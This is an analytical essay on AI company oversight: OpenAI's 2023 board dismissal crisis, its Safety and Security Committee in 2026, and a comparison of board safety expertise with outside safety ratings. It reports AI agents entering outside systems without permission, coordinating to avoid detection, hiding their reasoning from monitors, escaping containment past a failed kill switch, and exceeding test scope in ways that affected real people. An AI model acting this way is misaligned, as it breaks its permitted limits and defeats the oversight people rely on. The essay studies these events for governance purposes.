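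OpenAI didn't publish the report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted, so outsiders have only the new board's summary. McCauley doubted that Taylor could be impartial, because he had long known Altman, who had earlier proposed him for the board, but Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt either man's independence. The summary contains findings that were awkward for Altman, including that the old board's public statement had accurately described its reasons for firing him.

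McCauley's list and the review are compatible if "safety concerns" means a finding that a particular product was unsafe. The directors had concluded that they couldn't rely on what the chief executive told them, including about safety reviews, but they hadn't found that any particular product was unsafe.

### The case that others overruled the board

Outside directors can't test models themselves, so if the chief executive misleads them about which models have passed a review, they lose most of their ability to oversee safety, whether or not any model turns out to be dangerous. On this view, the board's loss of trust in Altman was a safety reason to remove him, and arguably a better one than a single bad test result. Sutskever made this connection in court, saying Altman's conduct was "not conducive to safe AGI," according to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*. The Mendocino Voice (2026)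 reported that David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's side paid as an expert, argued that a board can't accept a chief executive skipping a safety review even if the model proves safe.

The directors also had the legal right to act, as even the review accepted. The people who reversed their decision had large sums at stake. If the whole $25 billion had gone to those who signed the letter, they would have received an average of about $33 million each, though some held far more than others. Nadella has denied demanding Altman's reinstatement, according to People Matters' *Nadella defends Microsoft OpenAI partnership in Musk v Altman courtroom showdown*. But his offer of jobs made the staff's threat to leave believable.

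If this account is right, appointing safety-minded directors and letting them dismiss the chief executive protects the public much less than it appears to. Outsiders would also need to know who could make a dismissal fail, and what they stood to lose.

### The case that the board defeated itself

Toner testified that the dismissal had "no one single cause," only a pattern of behavior behind it. Murati, who supplied much of the evidence, described her concerns as "completely management related." The board therefore could not point to a danger that staff or the public would recognize.

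The board's evidence was also thin. Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati. He repeated her account of why Altman had left an earlier job, but didn't check it with the colleague she had heard it from. He later conceded that he hadn't known whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety review. Murati testified that she made sure it had, after Altman and a company lawyer gave her different accounts. Sutskever suggested in the memo several people the directors could interview, but he recalled no discussion of interviewing them. The board didn't look at Altman's or Brockman's personnel files either.

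Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced "in board matters." He hadn't expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal either way. Murati pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reported that Nadella couldn't get clear reasons from the board and called the affair "amateur city." In their letter, staff also attacked the board's process.

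On this account, the crisis suggests that safety-minded directors who remove a chief executive need experienced advisers, firsthand evidence and a successor who will defend the decision in public. It is weak evidence about whether such directors can stop a dangerous launch, because OpenAI's directors never tried to.

The directors had some excuse for their secrecy, because every extra interview made it more likely that Altman would hear of their plans and organize against them. But secrecy doesn't explain all of their mistakes. When lawyers asked Sutskever why he hadn't spoken to the people his memo named, he said it hadn't occurred to him. The directors could also have written a detailed explanation in private and published it on Friday. Poor preparation probably explains why the reversal took only days. Even a well-prepared board might have lost, because the staff had a lot of money at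 stake and an investor could employ them all.

### What the board needed from other people

A board's formal power to make a decision is effective only if the people whose cooperation it needs accept that decision. To make the dismissal last, OpenAI's directors needed a successor who would stay, employees who would work for that person, and investors and a computing supplier that would keep supporting the company. Toner said that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind." The directors had relied on Murati's evidence and given her the top job without making sure she would publicly support them.

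Elizabeth Holmes could ignore Theranos's directors because she held nearly all the shareholder votes. Altman prevailed even though he had only one of six votes on a board that had already dismissed him. The directors kept their legal powers throughout the five days, and the other three could have outvoted Sutskever even after he changed sides, but employees were leaving the company they governed.

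Halting a release, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can now do, should need less cooperation than firing a chief executive. The company doesn't have to find a new leader, and employees can keep their jobs and shares while they fix the problem. They might still rebel against a long or poorly explained delay, especially if a rival was about to launch something similar.

### The replacements

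While Altman negotiated his return, he texted Microsoft's executives about possible new directors. GeekWire's *‘Strong, strong no’* identifies many of the people they considered. Nadella objected to two because of their ties to competitors, and he suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined the board the following March. None of the people he suggested had a background in safety. He testified that he didn't think safety was the problem and that the board needed enough maturity to keep OpenAI from blowing up. He also pointed out that Altman had started the discussions and that the board could have ignored his advice.

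Taylor had been co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Summers had been Treasury secretary. In March 2024 OpenAI added Desmond-Hellmann, who had run the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. These three sat on the boards of companies such as Pfizer, Paramount and Shopify. In his 2024 complaint, reproduced in HackerNoon's *Microsoft's shadow looms over OpenAI* (2024), Musk called the first replacements "underqualified and compliant." "Underqualified" is hard to defend, because the new directors had far more experience running and overseeing large organizations than Toner or McCauley.

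The new directors had much less experience of AI safety than the old board. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that this worried her. The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate, because Toner's field was AI policy and the old board had been looking for a safety researcher. Its deepest technical knowledge came from Sutskever and Brockman, who both worked for Altman.

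The new board was better equipped to avoid the old one's procedural mistakes. It set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and tightened the rules on conflicts of interest, but it announced no requirement to tell directors about major launches in advance. It also had no AI safety specialist to judge a model's test results until Zico Kolter joined in August 2024.

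## Did OpenAI's safety committee change what the company did in 2026?

Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had twice formally asked the company to delay a model, and nobody had resisted. Over the next few months, OpenAI paused training twice and withheld a new model. There is no public evidence that the committee ordered any of this. The committee also did not prevent the incident that led to the first pause. In July, OpenAI models under test entered outside systems without permission, including those of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

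The incident is a good test of expert directors because it fell within the fields of two members, Paul Nakasone, who specializes in security, and the chair, Zico Kolter, who studies attacks on AI models. Both had also had time to learn the role. The Decoder listed them as members alongside Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman when the committee became independent in 2024, and Fortune (2025) still described a four-person panel over a year later. Kolter said in the Fortune article that the panel dealt with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", not only existential dangers.

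| Date in 2026 | Event | The SSC's known part |
|---|---|---|
| Months before July | Two employees warn executives about poor monitoring of models under test | None known |
| By May | Kolter testifies in Elon Musk's lawsuit | Had formally requested two delays |
| Late May to mid-July | Staff see early signs of trouble, but tests continue | None known |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its models' role in the Hugging Face break-in | Receives briefings and oversees the review, according to OpenAI |
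| August 7 | OpenAI pauses some work on its Astra model | None known |
| August 18 | OpenAI announces a two-week training pause and plans to rewrite its safety framework | None known |
| August 26 | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports on the incident | None known beyond overseeing OpenAI's review |
| September 3 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | Did not stop the release |
| September 9 | Paul Christiano joins the board | Gains a fifth member |
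| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI pauses training after another escape | None known |
| September 28 | OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | None known |
| October | Three dismissed safety researchers write to the SSC | No public reply known |
| November 16 to 18 | OpenAI names outside assessors and describes its new safeguards | None known |

### Two formal delays

The best evidence that the committee changes anything is Kolter's testimony, quoted in a report by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring. Kolter said the committee had "sort of formally requested" a delay twice. Many other times, he said, it had delayed a model by asking for information or more data before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back.

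Kolter had reasons to present the committee as active, since he chairs it and OpenAI was defending itself against Musk's lawsuit. But he was under oath, and the campaigners who quote him have no reason to flatter the company. The informal delays suggest that counting only formal vetoes would understate the committee's influence.

His mention of a "final review" suggests that the committee looks at models before they are released. But under OpenAI's written rules, the *Preparedness Framework*, the committee only "provides oversight" of executives' decisions.

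Nobody has said publicly which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Without those details, it is unclear whether the committee made a real difference by, say, holding up a launch for a month to fix a dangerous flaw, or only waited three days for a missing appendix. The lack of resistance from executives doesn't settle the question, because they have little reason to fight a delay that does them no harm.

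### What the committee might have prevented

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the tests before July's break-in. In late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw agents (models working on tasks on their own) communicating and using the internet without authorization. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 didn't know about the unauthorized communication or its significance. Not For Private Gain adds that on June 27, responders traced suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required." After an outage in early July, staff made repairs and resumed testing.

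OpenAI's security alert came on July 19, about eight weeks after the first sighting and three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in. A committee that met only as often as a typical large company's board would probably have met once in those eight weeks, but the meeting would have helped only if somebody had told the members what the team had seen.

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees emailed top executives months before the incident to say that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives told them the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. OpenAI has since told the newspaper that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

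OpenAI's own analysis suggests those emails were important. The company already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but wasn't running them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. Following the employees' advice would probably have prevented the break-in, though the version available in the spring may have been worse and the full emails aren't public.

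The committee's strongest power, halting a release, could not have prevented the incident. OpenAI (2026) says that the more capable of the models involved was a research prototype that it never intended to release. The committee would have needed to use its broader oversight of how OpenAI develops models. For instance, it could have asked which tests ran without monitoring, a question Nakasone and Kolter were both well qualified to ask. Perhaps neither did, or they got an incomplete answer. They may also have got a full answer and accepted the risk, as many security experts might have before seeing models behave this way.

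The outdated Preparedness Framework was an easier problem to spot. OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year. By September 2026, as Not For Private Gain pointed out, the company hadn't updated it for 17 months, and it still described OpenAI's corporate structure before the restructuring. It also lacked the safeguards for the most dangerous level of capability that OpenAI had promised to add before any model reached that level. OpenAI may have reviewed the document and decided not to change it, but a part-time director needs no technical knowledge to notice that a safety policy describes the company's old structure.

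The committee may have too little help. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the OpenAI Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to give away money. As of September, the Foundation had no chief executive either. It had added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but both also sit on the company's board and run businesses that are OpenAI customers. Without its own staff, a committee of part-time directors mostly sees what management shows it, as the boards of Boeing and Silicon Valley Bank did.

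### Briefings and pauses

The committee knew about the break-in by July 21. When OpenAI disclosed its models' role that day, it said it was "regularly briefing" the committee on new controls and their effects, and that the committee was overseeing the company's review of the incident. A week later, OpenAI said it would go through the findings with the committee and the staff Safety Advisory Group.

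Management had chosen the controls and was putting them in place while it briefed the committee, and a briefing doesn't require the committee's agreement. The members may have asked for changes, but OpenAI hasn't described any.

OpenAI also mentioned the committee when outsiders wanted answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that AI executives were demanding more details about the incident. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the committee was overseeing the review and that a technical report would follow. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided journalists' questions about the incident. The spokesperson's reply helped OpenAI's reputation while the company was releasing little information, but OpenAI did publish the promised report about five weeks later.

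On August 7, OpenAI acted on a different danger, its models' hacking ability. It said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the "Critical" level, at which a model could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI therefore paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the slowdown. OpenAI first published that framework in December 2023, before it set up the committee, so a threshold written in advance explains the pause at least as well as the committee does.

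The larger pause followed from both developments. On August 18, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company also promised to revise the Preparedness Framework and extended its monitoring to all tool-using training and tests of models above a certain capability. This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

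OpenAI deserves credit for these expensive measures. It also admitted that the July incident "should never have occurred" and that it should have responded faster to earlier warning signs. If OpenAI had cared only about appearances, it could have published less and resumed sooner.

It is harder to credit the committee, because OpenAI doesn't mention it in either of the August announcements about slowing down or in its main public summary of the incident. The omission is only weak evidence that the committee played no part, since executives may prefer to present a pause as their own decision and directors may prefer to work in private. Still, OpenAI did mention the committee in July, when it was asking the public to wait.

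Under the new rules, staff make the most urgent decisions. If the monitors raise a serious alert and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they must pause the activity, as Fortune (2026) also reported. A committee of outside directors couldn't respond that quickly, but it could insist on such a rule and later check how often staff had followed it.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July and divided its work among other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team but said that separate leaders for cyber, biological and other risks all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, wrote that this left no single team with a view of all the risks. If that is right, the committee depends more than before on one executive to combine the separate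 assessments.

### The outside investigation

Two outside organizations, the AI evaluator METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, investigated why the models had behaved as they did. They published their report on August 26, the same day OpenAI published its own. In a letter to Sam Altman, US Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote that outside audits and OpenAI's disclosures described agents that worried about getting caught and coordinated to avoid detection.

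Blumenthal also cited press reports that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the investigation, supplied data on only one week and limited other access. OpenAI says the unauthorized activity ran from May 12 to July 19, so one week is about a tenth of that period. Other researchers then found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers suggested that the company had learned of the posts by June. If so, it had another reason to tell the committee before July.

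METR and Redwood were studying the models' behavior, not who at OpenAI had made which decision. If the committee's members had hired METR themselves, they could have set the terms of the investigation and received the findings directly, like the experts who monitor clinical trials. Blumenthal asked what part the committee had played in the work with the auditors, when it had learned of the breaches, and whether the company had rejected any of its recommendations. He wanted answers by September 24, but no published reply is known.

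### A release, an escape and a model withheld

On September 3, eight days after the reports came out, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to Blumenthal, the company disclosed that the model was "less monitorable" than earlier ones and showed signs of hiding its reasoning when it knew someone was watching. OpenAI had just said that better monitoring would have caught the July incident early. The committee could have halted the release but did not.

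That is the hardest fact to reconcile with the view that the committee is a strong check on OpenAI. The members may have had good reasons for their decision. OpenAI had introduced tighter security and wider monitoring for Astra, and the committee may have already demanded some of those measures or delayed the launch. Kolter could have explained the decision in a paragraph without revealing anything sensitive. He is still not known to have commented publicly on the incidents.

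Christiano joined the committee six days after the launch. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that on September 20, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch failed. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1.

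So far, OpenAI had improved its response to escapes more clearly than its ability to prevent them. The August safeguards had not prevented another escape, even though Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI was confident enough to restart its largest training run on August 28. But this time the pause began on the day of the escape, whereas in the summer the company took about eight weeks after the first sighting to decide to stop the tests.

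OpenAI's decision on September 28 to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra looks more like prevention, because the company acted without waiting for the model to harm anyone outside it. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that OpenAI attributed the delay to concerns its researchers had raised. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar." It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior.

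OpenAI released one Astra model just before Christiano joined the committee and withheld the next one 19 days after he joined, but his arrival may not explain the difference because other things changed in those 19 days. A model had escaped again. On September 23, Altman had told the United Nations Security Council that OpenAI would slow down (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). OpenAI also announced its decision to withhold the model a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. The two models may also have differed enough that the same committee, applying the same standard, would have passed the first and stopped the second.

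The committee could also have influenced the decision without voting on it. Jain's team may have held the model back because it expected the committee to object, or because the committee had already asked for a higher standard. In either case, outsiders would see an executive making a voluntary choice, which is one reason the lack of a recorded veto proves little.

### The dismissed researchers' letter

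In October, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired the week before wrote to the committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another oversight body. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni said that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, which Balesni had also worked on. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

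The letter gives the researchers' side of a dispute. They denied leaking to the press and said they had followed the rules then in place when working with outsiders, while the company was still writing rules for an unprecedented investigation. Wang wrote that she had accidentally opened a sensitive email through access to an executive's inbox that she had tried to give up, and that she had reported the mistake within minutes. OpenAI may have had good reasons for the dismissals that the letter leaves out. But even if it did, researchers who can't tell why their colleagues lost their jobs may keep quiet to be safe.

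This affects the committee because its members depend on staff to report problems, and in the spring at least two warnings reached executives but went no further. According to the letter, Balesni had been trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models that nobody can monitor, and was discussing this with OpenAI board members and senior executives. Some directors therefore knew about the concern, though he doesn't say whether they sat on the committee or when he spoke to them.

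Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to avoid making models harder to monitor, and to protect open discussion between its researchers and the rest of the field. They were particularly worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR.

OpenAI announced on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that its outside assessors would be METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Their access fell short of the "employee-like" access that Altman had promised independent evaluators in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo would have to involve OpenAI before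 any substantive conversation with an employee who wasn't on an approved list.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Those are reasonable points about a pilot program, but assessors who could talk freely to staff would help a safety committee find out what managers weren't telling it. The committee could have asked for assessors with that freedom, though outsiders don't know whether it did.

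### The safeguards of the autumn

OpenAI tightened its rules again after the September escape. On September 28, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described training without a live internet connection. The company set its strongest models to attack the new barriers, and they found further ways out. This was preventive work because OpenAI was deliberately looking for weaknesses instead of learning about them from another company's security team.

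By November 18, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before release. The earlier review matters more for incidents like July's, because the main model involved was never going to be released. The committee's authority has grown since the spring if it takes part in the earlier review, but if only staff do, its clearest power still begins after a model has spent months inside the company.

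### The committee or the circumstances?

The argument that the committee made a difference is that OpenAI acted in 2026 as a company with a strong safety committee should. It accepted expensive pauses, withheld a model and wrote stricter rules. Kolter's testimony shows that the committee had delayed models before, so it plausibly pressed for some of these changes.

But OpenAI had plenty of other reasons to make them. Its models had broken into another company, which Blumenthal said could be a federal crime, and Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement. A company would probably stop and repair its systems after that, whoever sat on its board. If 95% of companies with an active committee would pause after such an incident, and 80% of companies with a passive one would, then someone who was 50% confident that OpenAI's committee was active should be only about 54% confident after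 seeing the pause. These percentages are invented, but the pause would be informative only if the 80% figure were much lower.

Employees were also putting pressure on OpenAI. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing development to match safeguards, and 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. OpenAI used the same word in the title of its August announcement. Hundreds of employees can put more pressure on a company than a few directors can, as the old board learned in 2023, and this time many of them wanted more caution.

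Some executives also seem to have wanted more caution. OpenAI has quoted its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as calling for "extreme caution" over the rapid rise of machine intelligence. The press and politicians also made it harder for OpenAI to do nothing, and the company was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic has no equivalent committee but also promised to let outside evaluators in, so OpenAI's promise isn't strong evidence of the committee's influence.

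These causes don't exclude each other. Executives who already wanted to slow down may have found it easier with Kolter's and Christiano's support, and the committee may have become more demanding after failing to prevent the first incident. The evidence is strongest that the committee had a modest effect on releases before the summer. The incidents are more likely than the committee to have caused the pauses, though the committee may have influenced how long they lasted or what OpenAI had to fix before resuming. Any effect the committee had was not enough to prevent the July break-in.

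### The documents that would settle it

A few internal documents would replace most of this guesswork:

- The committee's minutes and briefing papers from May to October, with dates. If members heard about the August pause only after executives had decided on it, the committee didn't cause it. The papers should also reveal whether anyone told the members about the sightings in late May.
- A list of every delay that the committee requested, with the model, the reason and the length. Kolter has already disclosed the number of formal requests, so the rest should be possible without exposing technical secrets.
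- The staff recommendations on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra, the executives' decisions and the committee's response to each. A comparison would show whether it applied a stricter standard after Christiano arrived.
- The approvals for restarting training on August 28 and after October 1. Restarting is a better test than pausing, because by then the emergency has eased and commercial pressure has returned.
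- The two employees' emails about monitoring, and the names of everyone who received them.
- The resolution in which the Foundation's board defined the committee's authority. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish it, along with the contract terms that say which "safety and security" decisions the committee covers.

OpenAI could publish much of this in the annual public report on its progress towards its mission, which its 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware requires. The first report was due around the end of October 2026. Some of the minutes may contain security details that should stay private, but the attorneys general could still ask to read those minutes.

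## Do companies with more safety expertise on the board have better safety records?

Of five leading American-owned AI developers, only OpenAI is known to have outside directors who specialize in AI safety or computer security. OpenAI's latest model cheated least in a December 2026 comparison, but Anthropic, which has no such directors, got the best grades in a broad outside rating of safety practices. Five companies are too few to show whether expert directors improve safety on average, though a single case can still disprove some simple claims.

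### Scoring the boards

Each company below scores one point for every outside member of its top oversight bodies who has researched AI safety or worked on defending computer systems. Those bodies are the parent company's board, plus the OpenAI Foundation's board for OpenAI and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) for Anthropic. Executives earn no points, because the board is supposed to check them. General experience of technology, medicine or government doesn't count either.

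OpenAI had two outside directors with safety expertise in June 2026, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, and a third, Paul Christiano, joined in September. Anthropic has none, because its one director with a career in AI safety research, Dario Amodei, is also its chief executive. No outside director of Alphabet, Meta or SpaceX is known to qualify, but some of those board lists date from 2025 and may omit a newer director who does.

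Other reasonable rules would give different scores. For example, if we counted expertise in national security policy, Anthropic would gain a point for the trustee Richard Fontaine and Meta would gain one for Robert Kimmitt.

### What the outside ratings measure

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to June 3, 2026. Each company's overall grade is the average across the six areas.

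Two of the indicators overlap with board structure, which makes the comparison slightly circular. One of the four governance indicators measures whether a company's legal structure enforceably puts safety ahead of profit, while the other three concern whistleblowing. One of the four safety framework indicators covers independent oversight of risk. If the reviewers weighted the indicators in each area equally, which they didn't have to, these two would make up about 8% of the overall grade. The legal structure indicator would make up a quarter of the governance grade, so that grade is much less useful for this comparison than the overall one.

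Without those two areas, the other four letter grades average 2.4 points for Anthropic, 2.1 for OpenAI, 2.0 for Google DeepMind, 0.8 for Meta and 0.4 for xAI. The order doesn't change, so the circularity doesn't explain it. None of the indicators measures what directors know about AI, so Anthropic can get a B for governance with no safety specialists among its trustees.

A bigger weakness is that the reviewers relied mostly on public information. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell a secretive company from a careless one. One indicator records whether the company answered the institute's own survey, which xAI didn't do this time. Companies that publish a lot, such as Anthropic, have an advantage.

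SaferAI, another nonprofit, rates the safety policies companies have written, including how the companies organize oversight, and updated its ratings in July 2026. The Index's own reviewers assign its grades, but the Index takes its safety framework indicators from SaferAI and draws on the same evidence, so SaferAI's ratings aren't a separate check on it. The table uses the Index's framework grades to cover these policies.

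*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, by the security startup Gray Swan (December 2026), measured how often AI agents cheated on tasks in 25 test scenarios, which is closer to a measure of results. Board structure isn't part of the cheating rate, so comparing it with board expertise isn't circular. But the rate doesn't measure whether a developer protects its model weights, listens to worried staff or reports incidents.

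| Company | Outside specialists, June 2026 | Outside specialists, late 2026 | Index: overall | Index: governance | Index: safety frameworks | Gray Swan: runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0 | 0 | C+ (2.66) | B | B− | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| OpenAI | 2 | 3 | C (2.28) | C | C+ | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google DeepMind | 0 | 0 | C (2.01) | C− | C | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
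| Meta | 0 | 0 | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C− | – |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | F (0.65) | F | D | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

The Index grades predate OpenAI's summer incidents and Christiano's appointment, so they should be compared with the June scores. The cheating rates should be compared with the later scores, although Christiano had been on the board for only about two months when GPT-6.2 Astra came out.

Cheating is also hard to count. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, uses an automated monitor to look for it in a model's reasoning and actions. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines cheating as going outside the scope of a task or doing something the rules explicitly prohibit, and treats its figures as minimums because the monitor may miss cases. With this kind of monitoring, a model that hid its reasoning could appear to cheat less than it did. OpenAI had disclosed that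 GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the same series, was harder to monitor than its predecessors, which is a reason for some caution about the 0.8% figure.

### Anthropic's expertise is inside the company

Anthropic leads five of the Index's six areas without an outside safety specialist. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes trustees "with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise." The four trustees in October 2026 had much more expertise in the other three fields than in AI safety. Christopher Stubbs, the newest, is an astrophysicist known for work on the expansion of the universe. Kahn reports that Stubbs has written about whether scientists can reproduce research done with AI, which is a useful interest but a different subject from model safety.

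Anthropic's AI safety expertise therefore comes mainly from its founders and staff. The Future of Life Institute attributes the company's lead partly to its transparency, safety framework and technical research, which are largely the work of employees. This can produce good safety work, but it gives outside directors few ways to tell when the work isn't good enough. METR, the AI evaluator, has found several cases where it wasn't.

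In a review published in May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, the danger that AI might speed up AI development too much to control. Anthropic then planned changes to the report, and METR updated its review to reflect them.

In its next report, *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew attention to a less publicized disclosure. For eleven months, until April 2026, the filters meant to stop models from helping people build biological weapons had not run on conversations with contractors. A director with no knowledge of biology might have discovered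 this by asking which conversations the filters covered.

In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk from misalignment was low. But they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

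This verdict is mixed but worrying for a board. If the risk is low because the models' capabilities are limited, it will rise as the models improve unless the safeguards improve too. The review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, even though it contained an unflattering judgment.

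A deeper review followed in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. It also found that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic lists an updated threshold for such research among the changes to its safety policy since February. The new threshold may well be better, but somebody independent should check a company's reasons for revising a limit around the time its models may be reaching it.

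The public can't easily do that checking. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster, a sensible reason that also serves the company's interests. Trustees who own no shares would be well placed to read the full version and say publicly whether the redactions hid anything that weakened the conclusion.

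### Models in other people's systems

Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, entered outside systems without permission. On July 30, nine days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own. It found them by searching about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests. All three happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet.

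That search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found records of it in August while gathering material for METR. The company then widened its search to about 481 million records, roughly 3,400 times as many as the first search covered. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those and found no other cases of similar severity.

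Anthropic deserves credit for the very large second search and for disclosing that the first one failed. But the fourth incident came to light because an outside evaluator was about to look at the records. Nothing public suggests that a director or trustee had asked how complete the first search was.

UK AISI reported a separate case on August 4. It had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI chose the setup, and has since stopped giving models internet access as standard in these tests, but the model's behavior came from Anthropic's training. The safeguards that Anthropic adds for public release were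 off.

Anthropic handled Congress less well than it handled the search. Its letter to Congress blamed the incidents on the configuration error rather than on misaligned goals in the model, and the company later backed away from the letter. A configuration error explains how Claude reached the internet but not why it kept going once it got there. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei has since accepted that the company could have handled the letter better.

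### What the Trust has done

Little is publicly known about what the Trust has done besides choosing directors and new trustees. Its members advise Anthropic's leaders in private. It isn't known to have removed a director, asked for a delay, or commented on METR's reviews or the incidents.

The Trust has passed up at least one visible opportunity to act. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it may request an outside review of the company's risk report, but as of August it had not done so. The trustees may have thought a request unnecessary because Anthropic was already working with METR. But Anthropic set the terms of that work, including its own right to veto the October review. If the Trust had commissioned the review, it could have pressed for wider access and received the findings before management could comment on them.

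Critics think the Trust is weak by design. Mowshowitz points out that founders and employees together can overrule it. He also argues that Anthropic, in the filing for its share sale, plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI safety, criticized Anthropic's conduct more broadly. He cited, among other things, the letter to Congress and a revised safety policy that dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable.

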